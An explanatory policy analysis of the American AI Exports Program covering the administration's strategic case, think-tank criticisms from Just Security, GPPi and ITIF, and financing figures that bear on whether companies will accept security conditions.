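The Trump administration defends its AI exports programme by arguing that the world will depend on some country's AI, and that it should be America's. The White House wants to reduce reliance on rivals' systems, strengthen ties with allies and spread American standards. The America First Policy Institute adds that government backing lets officials attach security conditions to deals. It also points to mobile phones, where a European standard won over 90 percent of the market against an American rival that some thought technically better. The comparison is imperfect because a phone has to use the same standard as its network, whereas a programmer can often replace one language model with another fairly easily. Replacing a whole system of data, software and trained staff is harder.

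In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Just Security, 2026), Winter-Levy and Tawil accept the strategic logic but argue that the programme risks taking credit for deals companies would have made anyway, while offering foreign governments little to attract them. They want the administration to use it as economic statecraft. The number of applications gives their criticism some support. Officials said the 78 they received exceeded expectations, but former Commerce officials had expected far more, according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026).

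Others want the government to do less. ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours open technology markets, asked the department in its *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025) to help companies export and not to act as a gatekeeper. It also asked that the programme promote openness and competition as an alternative to AI sovereignty. That would suit American suppliers, but a health ministry still wouldn't know what happens if the service stops.

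Winter-Levy and Tawil's criticism also matters for security, because companies will accept extra conditions only if the reward is worth it. According to IFP, the government's two main export lenders have about $305 billion for all kinds of projects over six years, less than half of what the largest American cloud companies expected to invest in AI in 2026 alone. The America First Policy Institute proposes reserving about $75 billion for the programme. Without money on that scale, a company that can already sell abroad has little financial reason to accept costly security conditions, although faster export licences might persuade one that sells advanced chips.
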